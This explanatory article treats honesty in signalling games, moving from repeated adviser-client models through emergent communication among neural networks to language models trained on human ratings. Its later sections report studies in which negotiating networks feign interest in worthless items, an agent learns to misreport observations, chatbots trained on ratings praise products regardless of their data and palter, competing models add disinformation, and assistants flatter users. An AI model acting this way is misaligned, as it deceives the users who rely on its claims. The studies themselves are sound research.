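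This honesty is weaker than the kind the grim trigger supports. The adviser is only indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so any small extra gain from a particular lie would make him tell it. Margaria and Smolin say that their proof does not extend to speakers whose payoffs depend on the facts. The client also has to buy some products without advice, at an average loss of 0.2 each, which she does only because the alternative is permanent babbling.

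### The policy an adviser would prefer

An adviser who could bind himself to a policy in advance would praise every good product and lie about two thirds of the bad ones. If 40 out of 100 products are good, he would praise those 40 and 40 of the 60 bad ones. A praised product would then have an even chance of being good, which is just enough for the client to buy, so the adviser would sell 80% of the time.

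| The adviser's policy | His average payoff | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Overstating, if she trusts the policy | 0.8 | 0 |

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The adviser must be able to commit, because at any one meeting he would gain by praising the remaining bad products too. Best and Quigley examined whether concern for his reputation could replace a binding promise. In their model, a patient adviser meets a series of clients who each care only about their own purchase. The products are independent of one another, and each client sees all the adviser's past advice and some evidence of how the products turned out.

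They proved that reputation gives the adviser the payoff from the best policy he could commit to only if that policy is honest. They call a policy honest if what he knows always determines what he says, so even an adviser who never says anything useful would qualify. In the product example the best policy is dishonest, and he cannot average more than 0.4 even if clients learn the quality of every past product.

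An adviser would sometimes lie about a bad product and sometimes tell the truth only if both were equally good for him, so the trust he loses by lying must cancel out the sale he gains. If by chance he told the truth every time, he would be no worse off than if he had lied, but he would sell only the good products, which are 40% of all products. An adviser who always lied about bad products would do no better, because clients would stop buying.

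Lies can still occur in equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.91, for example, clients could ignore the adviser for three meetings after each lie and then trust him again. He then loses 0.4 × (0.91 + 0.83 + 0.75), almost exactly the 1 he gained by lying, so he is willing to lie about two thirds of the bad products. He averages 0.4, the same as if he were honest, but the clients get nothing instead of 0.4. Best and Quigley call these alternating periods of trust and distrust trust cycles.

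They also found a simple device that gives a patient adviser the full 80%, provided that clients later see exactly what he knew. He privately rolls a die before each meeting and follows a published rule of calling a bad product good if the die shows 1 to 4. He reveals the roll after the client has decided. She can't tell at the time whether his praise is sincere, but later clients can check whether he kept to the rule and punish him only if he didn't. By the same calculation as before, he needs a discount factor of only 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The device makes his record more informative and his word more persuasive, yet he deceives clients more often than he would without it.

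A more patient client can have a similar effect without meaning to. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a speaker who never finds out what the listener does and a listener who can only count messages. In the product example, the client could expect the adviser to praise 80% of products over a long run of meetings and ignore any praise beyond that quota. The adviser cares only about the number of sales, so he gains nothing by changing which products he praises and may as well follow the overstating policy. A quota of 40% would support honesty for the same reason.

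Jain's result depends on a definition of equilibrium that allows the parties to forgo small gains. An adviser who discounts the future would gain by using up his praise early in each run, whatever the quality of the products. If he is patient, this gain is small enough for him to forgo under Jain's definition. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), whose work Jain discusses, required both parties to respond exactly optimally. Under that standard, repetition without feedback does not improve the payoff of an adviser who wants the same thing whatever the facts.

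### When clients do not know how scrupulous the adviser is

Dishonest advisers can also profit from the existence of more scrupulous ones. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) models an adviser whose aversion to lying lowers his payoff by *c* for each lie, where a sale is worth 1. The value of *c* never changes, and only he knows it. As in the example, there are two possible states, clients would not buy without advice, and each client cares only about one purchase but sees the whole record of advice and outcomes.

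If clients knew *c*, the adviser could not average more than 0.4, however patient he was. If they are unsure, an adviser with a low cost can behave for a time like one with a higher cost, whom clients trust more. The adviser with the highest possible cost has no more trusted type to imitate, so he still cannot average more than 0.4. Pei first assumed that every possible cost is below 1, so any adviser would lie about a bad product to a client who believed him. As the highest possible cost approaches 1, the best equilibrium payoff for each type of very patient adviser approaches what he would earn with a binding promise. With the numbers used here, this is 0.4 + 0.4(1 − *c*). An adviser who doesn't mind lying can get close to 0.8, and one with a cost of 0.25 can get close to 0.7.

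Pei then added advisers with lying costs above 1, who would rather lose a sale than lie. If advisers can first say whether they are of this kind, the results for the others still hold in some equilibria. Those who claim to be scrupulous must then be honest, while those who admit they are not go on to overstate. If advisers can only recommend products, the possibility of an extremely honest adviser can reduce what dishonest ones earn. Other scrupulous advisers can then secure the honest payoff by imitating him, so they have less reason to behave in ways that make liars harder to identify.

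These results describe the best equilibrium for the adviser, which is not necessarily the one that people would reach, and Pei describes the main result as a proof of concept. It still counts against the idea that a good reputation comes only from honesty. Even when clients know that every possible adviser would deceive them if he could, a patient adviser may still sell them a bad product half the time that he praises one.

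### Punishments that both would rather call off

The grim trigger has another weakness. After the first lie, the adviser and client are supposed to babble forever and get 0 each, although both would be better off if she trusted him again and he went back to being honest. They can talk, so they could agree to forget the lie. But if he expects her to forgive him, nothing deters him from lying in the first place.

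Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore looked for equilibria that are weakly renegotiation-proof. In such an equilibrium, the parties never reach a point where both would prefer to behave as they would after some other history. Economists generally regard this as a minimum requirement for a credible agreement. Permanent babbling does not meet it, because both parties do better with honest talk.

Their main theorem applies when the client has a single best action in each state, a different one for each, and the adviser sometimes prefers an action that is best for her in another state. Her payoff then falls short of the full-information payoff by at least some fixed amount, at every discount factor. The model also assumes that both parties are long-lived, that the states are independent from one meeting to the next, and that there are enough messages to describe them.

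The adviser and the client can call off a punishment only if both want to, so the client can enforce one that is at least as good for her as the normal arrangement. In the product example, if she normally gets the full 0.4, the only punishment that also gives her 0.4 is to go on trusting honest advice, which doesn't punish the adviser. The adviser could then call every product good and sell them all. To have an effective threat, the client must settle for less than 0.4 in normal times.

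One solution has three phases. The numbers here are chosen to fit Kivinen and Kuzmics's general construction.

| Phase | What the adviser does | What the client does | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tells the truth | Buys every good product and a third of the bad ones | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After he lies | Tells the truth | Buys 55% of the products he calls good and no others | 0.22 | 0.22 |
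| After she breaks the arrangement | Calls 40% of bad products good | Buys whatever he calls good | 0.64 | 0.16 |

After a lie, the adviser is punished by having to be honest while making fewer sales, and another lie would restart the punishment. Even if he lied throughout, he would sell only 55% of the time, compared with his usual 60%. The client gets slightly more than usual during the punishment, so she won't agree to end it early. The third phase is necessary because she is supposed to buy some products that she knows are bad, and she would otherwise refuse them. In that phase, the adviser does better than usual. No phase is better for both of them than another, so they never both want to skip one.

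Among arrangements that waste nothing, very patient parties can sustain this kind of agreement only if the client buys more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the bad products. She then gets less than 0.23 per meeting, compared with 0.4 under the grim trigger. The adviser stays completely honest and in return makes sales he would not otherwise make.

The savings example is similar. The adviser tells the client exactly what share is right for her, and she invests slightly more, exceeding that share by less than 5 points (half the bias). Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that he could instead overstate the share a little while she pretends to believe him. She would learn just as much and invest the same amount, but he would no longer be saying what he believes. The equilibrium therefore guarantees that his advice is fully informative, but not that it is literally true.

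They first assume that after every meeting each party can see the other's whole strategy, including the probability of each choice. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the main theorem also holds if the parties see only the facts, the message and the action. The assumption that the client has a single best action matters more. If she could buy the same product from another shop at the same price, she could punish a lie by listening to the adviser and buying elsewhere, at no loss to herself, and full honesty would survive renegotiation.

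### From possible to likely

Patience and good records do not eliminate babbling. Margaria and Smolin note that it remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. The theory therefore does not guarantee that two people who could sustain honest advice will do so.

An experiment suggests that they often don't. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play a repeated laboratory game in which honest advice was an equilibrium. Experimenters usually find more honesty in one-shot games than theory predicts, but the outcomes in this repeated game looked more like babbling. Wilson and Vespa attribute this to a failure to agree on how to share the gains from honest advice. Honesty did emerge when the players could coordinate on paying an "information rent". Kivinen and Kuzmics's client pays this kind of rent by knowingly buying bad products.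 A single experiment can't establish how people behave in general, but this one shows that a longer relationship need not make them more honest.

The adviser must also stay recognisable to clients. If he could start again under a new name after each lie, he would lose nothing by lying. When strangers meet at random, they can in principle punish a lie by becoming dishonest with everyone they meet, which eventually harms the liar too. But Wilson and Vespa (2019) prove in their *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* that, in the version of their experiment with strangers, no equilibrium of this kind in which players do not randomise leads to efficient and fully honest advice.

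Records help only as far as they are accurate. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models an online marketplace where a seller's false descriptions of refurbished phones enter the record only when someone detects them. Buyers take the posted score as the seller's actual rate of honesty. If the adviser in the product example overstated to clients who read his record this way, 40 of every 80 products he praised would be bad. If a quarter of those false recommendations were detected, his record would show only 10. A record of false statements also does not protect clients from an adviser who misleads them with true statements.

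Clients who cannot check advice against the facts may judge it by what they already believe. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) summarises research on speakers who want a reputation for expertise, which often finds that they slant their reports towards the listener's prior beliefs. For example, an adviser who suspects that a popular product is bad may call it good because the client would think him incompetent for disagreeing with her. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies related models to AI agents that earn a reward when a user delegates a task to them. The user is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, and the agent must weigh the reward for being chosen now against its reputation later.

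## Neural networks that invent a code

The adviser and client shared a language, and the theory assumed that they had already worked out their best strategies. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning start with neither. Their symbols mean nothing at first, and each network only gradually becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups used such networks to find out how much conflict of interest there can be before learned communication fails.

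### One step of training

A referential game is a signalling game in which the speaker sees an object and the listener has to pick it out from the message alone. Suppose the object is a red or a blue ball and the speaker can say "ka" or "bo". Each player is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input into probabilities for each possible output. The weights start out random. Say the speaker is equally likely to use either word for either ball, while the listener happens to pick red 60% of the time on hearing "ka". One step of training then goes like this:

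1. The speaker sees the red ball and draws a word from its probabilities. The word is "ka".
2. The listener receives "ka" and draws a choice from its own probabilities. It picks red.
3. The choice is correct, so both receive a reward of 1. Their average so far is 0.5, so this is 0.5 better than usual.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights of both networks to make what they just did more likely.

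The usual algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the speaker's weights θ by

Δθ = η × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*m* | *i*)

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is the average reward, and π(*m* | *i*) is the probability of message *m* for object *i*. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability, and η sets the step size. If η is 1 and each probability has its own weight, the speaker's chance of saying "ka" for red rises from 50% to 62%, and the listener's chance of picking red on hearing "ka" rises from 60% to 69%. If the listener had picked blue, the reward would have been below average, and the speaker's chance of saying "ka" for red would have fallen to 38%.

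Over many rounds, the listener's accidental initial bias becomes a code. With the opposite bias, "ka" would probably have come to mean blue, so the code is a convention in David Lewis's sense.

The algorithm uses the payoffs in the third step. If the networks share a reward, it reinforces words that help the listener, but if each network has its own reward, it reinforces any words that increase the speaker's reward, whether they inform or mislead the listener.

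### Haggling over peppers and cherries

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, compared the two kinds of reward. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has private values for the items, and they take turns until one accepts the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varies at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the agent that made the last offer could demand nearly everything.

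The agents had two possible communication channels. One showed each agent the other's offers, which were binding if accepted. The other carried strings of symbols that initially had no meaning and did not bind the sender. When only the symbol channel was open, the agents still made offers, but each had to accept or refuse the other's offer without seeing it.

Cao and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 batches of 128 games and repeated the training 20 times. They measured success as a fraction of the highest total the two agents could have reached together.

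| Open channels | Each agent rewarded for its own share | Both rewarded for the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and visible offers | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The symbols did not help the selfish agents, but visible offers did, and the agents moved towards a compromise over successive turns. Agents with a shared reward did best with symbols alone, but they reached 0.95 even without communication, because a more careful division gains little over an agent simply taking everything it values.

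The researchers also trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from their messages. Its predictions were right 20% of the time when it had no useful information. From the selfish agents' messages, it correctly predicted 21% of one agent's values and 25% of the other's. When the agents shared a reward, it correctly predicted 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first's. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the game gave them the same role.

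The selfish agents mostly babbled, repeating a single symbol rather than lying. Cao and colleagues say this agrees with Crawford and Sobel, whose theory they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That reading overstates the theory, which allows rough but honest messages when the conflict is moderate. Cao and colleagues also suspect that the result depends partly on the agents having no memory of earlier games, and suggest that repeated play could make talk more credible by allowing punishment.

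Recognising a partner did not by itself make selfish agents more cooperative. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial (rewarded for the total). When only one of the ten was prosocial and agents could see each other's offers, a selfish agent that moved first earned 0.81 of its own maximum against the prosocial one. This rose to 0.96 when it could tell its partners apart, because knowing which one was generous helped it take more.

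### How much conflict communication can survive

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) varies how much the interests of a sender and a receiver conflict. The sender knows a target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a point. The sender wants this point to be as close as possible to its target, while the receiver has its own target a fixed angle further round, called the bias. At a bias of 0° their interests coincide, and at 180° whatever one gains the other loses. If the receiver has no information about the targets, its choice is on average 90° away from each of them.

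If the sender revealed its target exactly, the receiver could choose its own ideal point, and the sender would miss its target by the size of the bias. With a bias of 60°, both would do better than without communication. With a bias of 120°, the receiver would still gain, but the sender would be 30° worse off than if it had said nothing.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the networks communicated less as the conflict grew, and hardly at all once the bias reached 120°. They also distinguished communication from manipulation, since a message can influence a receiver without benefiting it. So in a competitive game, a receiver's response to messages is not enough to show that the two agents are cooperating.

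Their networks communicated even where equilibrium theory gives little reason to expect it. In the savings example, the adviser's two ranges covered 30 and 70 percentage points. Each range on such a scale must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 40 points. On a circle, each range can't be longer than the one before it, because the last range is followed by the first, so no code of this kind is an equilibrium for any bias between 0° and 180°. A plausible explanation is that the sender keeps shifting its messages in its own favour and the receiver keeps correcting for the shift, so some information gets through even though the code never settles.

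According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), game theorists ask whether informative communication is self-enforcing, whereas reinforcement learning researchers ask whether training will lead agents to use a channel.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game. They could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the symbol channel, but when they changed how the game ended, selfish agents learned to communicate. They conclude that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it. This is a weaker condition than a shared reward, so the result counts against Cao and colleagues' suggestion that language needs cooperative agents. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports good results with self-interested agents trained with a method designed for signalling games.

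More recent negotiating agents can use an existing language instead of inventing one. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of language models that could talk before dividing resources to pairs that could not. When the models' goals competed, talking raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. This suggests that Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had difficulty partly because they lacked a common language. But language models also differ from those agents in their training and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared language.

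### Learning to feign interest

A common language also gives a selfish agent more ways to mislead. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis (not the philosopher), Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to negotiate in English. Two parties divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each party has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

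The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then improved this network with reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, a copy of the network negotiated against the original and received its own score as its reward. In planning, the network drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

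The table shows average scores, with the partner's score in brackets. Failed negotiations count as 0.

| Negotiator | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

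Against the imitator, pursuing points clearly raised the negotiator's score. Against people, the negotiator with both improvements outscored its partners but scored no higher than the imitator had. It often repeated the same demand in different words, and many people preferred to get nothing rather than give in. The two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases where their models feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as a concession. In one negotiation, only the two hats earned points for the network with both improvements, at 5 points each. It offered its human partner the ball in return for everything else, including four books worth nothing to it. When the partner refused, it proposed taking just the hats and leaving the partner the rest. It scored 10 out of 10 and the partner scored 6.

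The network stated nothing false in this exchange. It made two offers, and the partner could have accepted either. The offer therefore complied with Quality, narrowly understood, like Janet's answer about Valentino in Asher and Lascarides's example. It misled the partner through an implicature, since someone who asks for the books presumably wants them.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the people in their data were generally honest, so a network trained to imitate them would give a deceptive message a low probability even when it would earn a high score. The researchers did not program the deception. They do not report how often each version of the network used it, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

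The training also made deception easier than it would be with a partner that learns. The practice partner was fixed, so being deceived in one negotiation could not lead it to discount messages in the next. The researchers kept it fixed because the networks' language drifted away from English when both learned. This kept the words' meanings stable, but it also left the partner easy to deceive, as ListenerBot was.

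*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a similar arrangement with learned signals. The researchers trained a cooperative team, froze its behaviour, and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise its own reward. They expected this agent to misreport its observations when the agents competed for limited rewards. Such an agent can exploit signals that the team learned to rely on when all its members shared a goal.

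### Messages that change nothing

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can be misleading to judge whether agents are communicating by checking whether their messages match the facts or their later actions. The paper distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages affect what the receiver does.

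In their experiment, two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent had its own payoffs, which the researchers drew at random for every round. One agent learned to send messages that indicated what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues measured this relationship with a quantity called speaker consistency:

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) × log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

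The sum runs over every pair of action *a* and message *m*. It is 0 if messages reveal nothing about the sender's actions. If two equally common messages perfectly reveal which of two equally common actions will follow, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

With two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.202. The researchers then retrained the agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that no agent could benefit from sending informative messages. Speaker consistency barely changed, at 0.198. The messages matched the actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. When the researchers gave the agents separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

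To measure listening directly, the researchers changed only the message the receiver saw. If the receiver chooses left 70% of the time whatever the message, the message has no causal influence on its action. Influence was within 2% of the lowest possible value in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The receiver could already predict the sender's action from the payoff table, so the messages added little information.

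The listener ignored the messages even though they were informative, so this is not babbling. An observer who checked only the sender could mistake its informative messages, a side effect of the network's design, for adherence to the maxim of Quality.

The problem persisted in a repeated version of the experiment, in which the agents remembered the previous five rounds and took future rewards into account. Speaker consistency was 0.169 with real messages and 0.195 with random replacements. This result does not support Cao and colleagues' hope that repeated play would make talk useful, but it isn't a full test, because the game was not designed to let agents catch and punish a liar.

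The negotiators with a shared reward pass a stricter test than Lowe and colleagues' agents do. Their messages revealed one agent's values, and opening the symbol channel also raised their joint reward from 0.95 to 0.99. Lowe and colleagues consider such an increase strong evidence of communication, but recommend measuring causal influence as well. Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages carried no useful information.

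Later papers make similar distinctions. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies agents in separate environments with few observations in common, and records both whether they coordinate and whether they interpret signals in the same way. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studies repeated games between language models, and separates the effect of a message's strategic content from the effect of receiving any text at all.

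### Brevity needs a cost

Two networks that share a reward and communicate successfully may still be less brief than Manner requires. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained a speaker to identify 1,000 items to a listener. The items varied in frequency, as words do in a human language, and the most common came up in 13% of rounds, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation.

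In the setting most like a human language, the networks did the reverse and gave the most common items the longest messages. The average message was 29.40 symbols long, and the limit was 30. The networks had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, so two symbols and an end marker would have been enough to tell all 1,000 items apart. They identified more than 99% of the items correctly.

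Chaabouni and colleagues traced this preference for long messages to the listener. Untrained speakers did not favour long messages, but untrained listeners could tell trained speakers' long messages apart more easily than shorter codes, because the long messages produced more distinct internal states. Speakers faced no penalty for using more symbols, so training favoured what was easiest for the listener. The researchers point to experiments in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

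They then added a penalty for length. In this experiment, training minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward. The original loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the correct item. The new loss is

*L*′ = *L* + α × |*m*|

where |*m*| is the length of the message. With α = 0.5, a message of 30 symbols adds 15 to the loss, more than twice the 6.9 that a listener loses by giving all 1,000 items the same probability. The penalty therefore makes the old code a bad bargain.

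| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks with a penalty of 0.5 per symbol | 7.22 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

With the penalty, common items received shorter messages, though the code remained less efficient than English. Higher penalties made the networks harder to train. In a setting with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 produced a code close to the shortest possible, but with larger penalties the researchers could not get the networks to communicate at all. This is probably because an untrained speaker can reduce its loss at once by saying less, but needs many rounds to develop messages the listener understands.

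The shared reward therefore produced a usable code, but messages became brief only when the researchers penalized length. This penalty plays the same role as the cost term that accounts for Manner in the Rational Speech Act model.

People can also be brief because listeners work out what a speaker has left unsaid. *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) adds this kind of reasoning to codes that agents learn through reinforcement learning. If agents learned symbols for the game with three faces, a listener that reasons this way could infer "no hat" from the symbol for glasses, so the speaker wouldn't need a longer message or a new symbol.

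## Language models rewarded by the people who read them

The networks in *Deal or No Deal?* first imitated human negotiators and then learned to raise their own scores. Developers train chatbots in a similar order, but much of the later reward depends on how someone judges an answer. A chatbot is a language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns a human language from the start, so it doesn't face the problem Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had with meaningless symbols. Whether it also learns to be honest depends on what its training rewards.

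### Three stages of training

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next word more probable across a huge collection of text. The network has no listener at this stage and isn't rewarded for being believed. If its output is mostly truthful and relevant, this is because the people who wrote the text mostly were, for their own reasons.

A model trained to imitate text learns the form of a statement more reliably than the knowledge behind it. People who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it, so most birthdays in print come from someone who knew the date. A model can learn what such sentences look like without learning the dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. The proof compares generating valid statements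 with the easier task of telling them from errors. Roughly, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on the easier task. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such errors violate the second half of Quality, which forbids saying things without adequate evidence.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare answers, and developers usually train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models learn a bias from raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

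In the third stage, the reward depends on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Flattery doesn't help here, but the program usually checks only the final result and gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

None of the three stages puts the model in the position of the adviser, who stayed honest to keep a returning client's trust. Pretraining has no client. A rater scores an answer and moves on, and a fixed reward model applies the same standards even after many misleading answers have scored well. Users of the finished chatbot can stop trusting it, but this changes the model only if the developer uses their experience as new training data.

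### Approval as a payoff

Rating a chatbot's answers is a kind of signalling game. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether the cheapest television in a shop has 8K resolution, and the chatbot's data show that it does not. The shopper can see only the price and rates the answer before buying. In this invented example, the shopper gives 5 points for a welcome "yes", 3 for a disappointing "no", and 1 for a "yes" they recognise as false.

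If the shopper spots the lie with probability *q*, lying earns an average of 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is below 1/2. The shopper's later regret doesn't affect the reward, because the rating has already been counted.

The chatbot is rewarded for a favourable reaction whatever the facts, like the adviser who earned a commission on good and bad products alike. If the two parties adjust to each other, a single such interaction ends in babbling. If raters instead keep believing what they read, lying earns more reward. But when they can check most answers before rating them, *q* is high and honesty earns more. Approval therefore supports Quality only to the extent that raters can judge the facts at the time of rating.

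### An assistant that promises too much

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping assistant in this position. They used 1,200 scenarios from a virtual marketplace, each with three products and a user looking for a particular feature. They made three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They compared the small open model Llama-3-8b before and after ratings-based training. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

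| What the assistant's data showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three cases were equally common, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims had support in its data before the training. Only 39% did afterwards, barely more than the 33% it would have reached by praising every product. This is close to the noise equilibrium in the rejection game, where the speaker makes the favoured claim regardless of the facts. Evaluators were nevertheless happier, and gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating.

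To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also gave it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it assigned to an answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores 0, because its claims depend on the truth even though they reverse it. The training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly remained able to represent the facts but became less committed to reporting them. A multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief, but the false claims themselves are easy to verify, since the researchers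 had set the facts.

The training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Such an answer can satisfy Quality, narrowly understood, while violating Quantity and exploiting the listener's assumption that nothing important is missing. Paltering also became more harmful to users' decisions, with its estimated loss rising from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's measure of utility, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. These estimates depend on a language model that classified the answers. Its labels usually matched those of the majority of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another.

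### Rating an answer after its consequences

The obvious remedy is to delay the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulation of what happened next. In one example, a customer wants an 8K television. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely says two of the options are 8K, while the one trained on delayed ratings says none are.

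In a study with people, the hindsight-trained assistants led to better outcomes, higher long-term satisfaction and less regret. In the television example above, hindsight training corresponds to raising *q*, because an evaluator who has seen the purchase go wrong will no longer reward the false "yes". Liang and colleagues explain more generally that an immediate rating depends on the rater's forecast of the outcome, which the answer can distort, and that observing the outcome removes this distortion.

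The model still never interacts with the same person twice in this arrangement, but hindsight brings the consequences of a lie into its payoff, as the returning client did for the adviser. This works only as well as developers can simulate those consequences, which is harder for, say, a career decision than for buying a television.

### Competing for customers and voters

Companies may also reward a model for winning an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose between them.

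One training method taught the model to reproduce the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check for misrepresentation or disinformation. The results below are for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
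|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales gain is for Llama trained by the first method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. These are also relative increases from a low base. For Llama's sales pitches, 14.0% amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

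The clearest rise is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation went from about 17 to 49. This is a rise of about four standard errors if the before and after figures are treated as separate samples. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by about two standard errors. Across all the harms they measured, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, El and Zou found an increase in nine of ten combinations of model and harm. The results suggest that competition for approval often weakens Quality.

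Some of the misleading details were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone, and one post raised a death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the reward depended only on the audience's choice, and the audience could not discover an error and hold it against the writer. Real readers also favored the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

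### Flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that studies of it measure very different behaviors, from accepting false claims to endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel. Changing a correct answer to please someone breaks the maxim of Quality, and leaving out a criticism the user needs breaks the maxim of Quantity.

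*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

| Instructions | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on neutral questions |
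|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 20.3% | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| None | 50.5% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mild agreement | 58.8% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strong agreement | 71.6% | 8.7% | 53.6% |

The last column shows that the instructions hardly affected what the model could answer when nobody was pressing it, but they did affect whether it stuck to an answer. Even without special instructions, the model was often too accommodating. When it heard each side of the same personal conflict in turn, it told both parties they were not at fault in about a quarter of 1,591 cases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o showed agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks.

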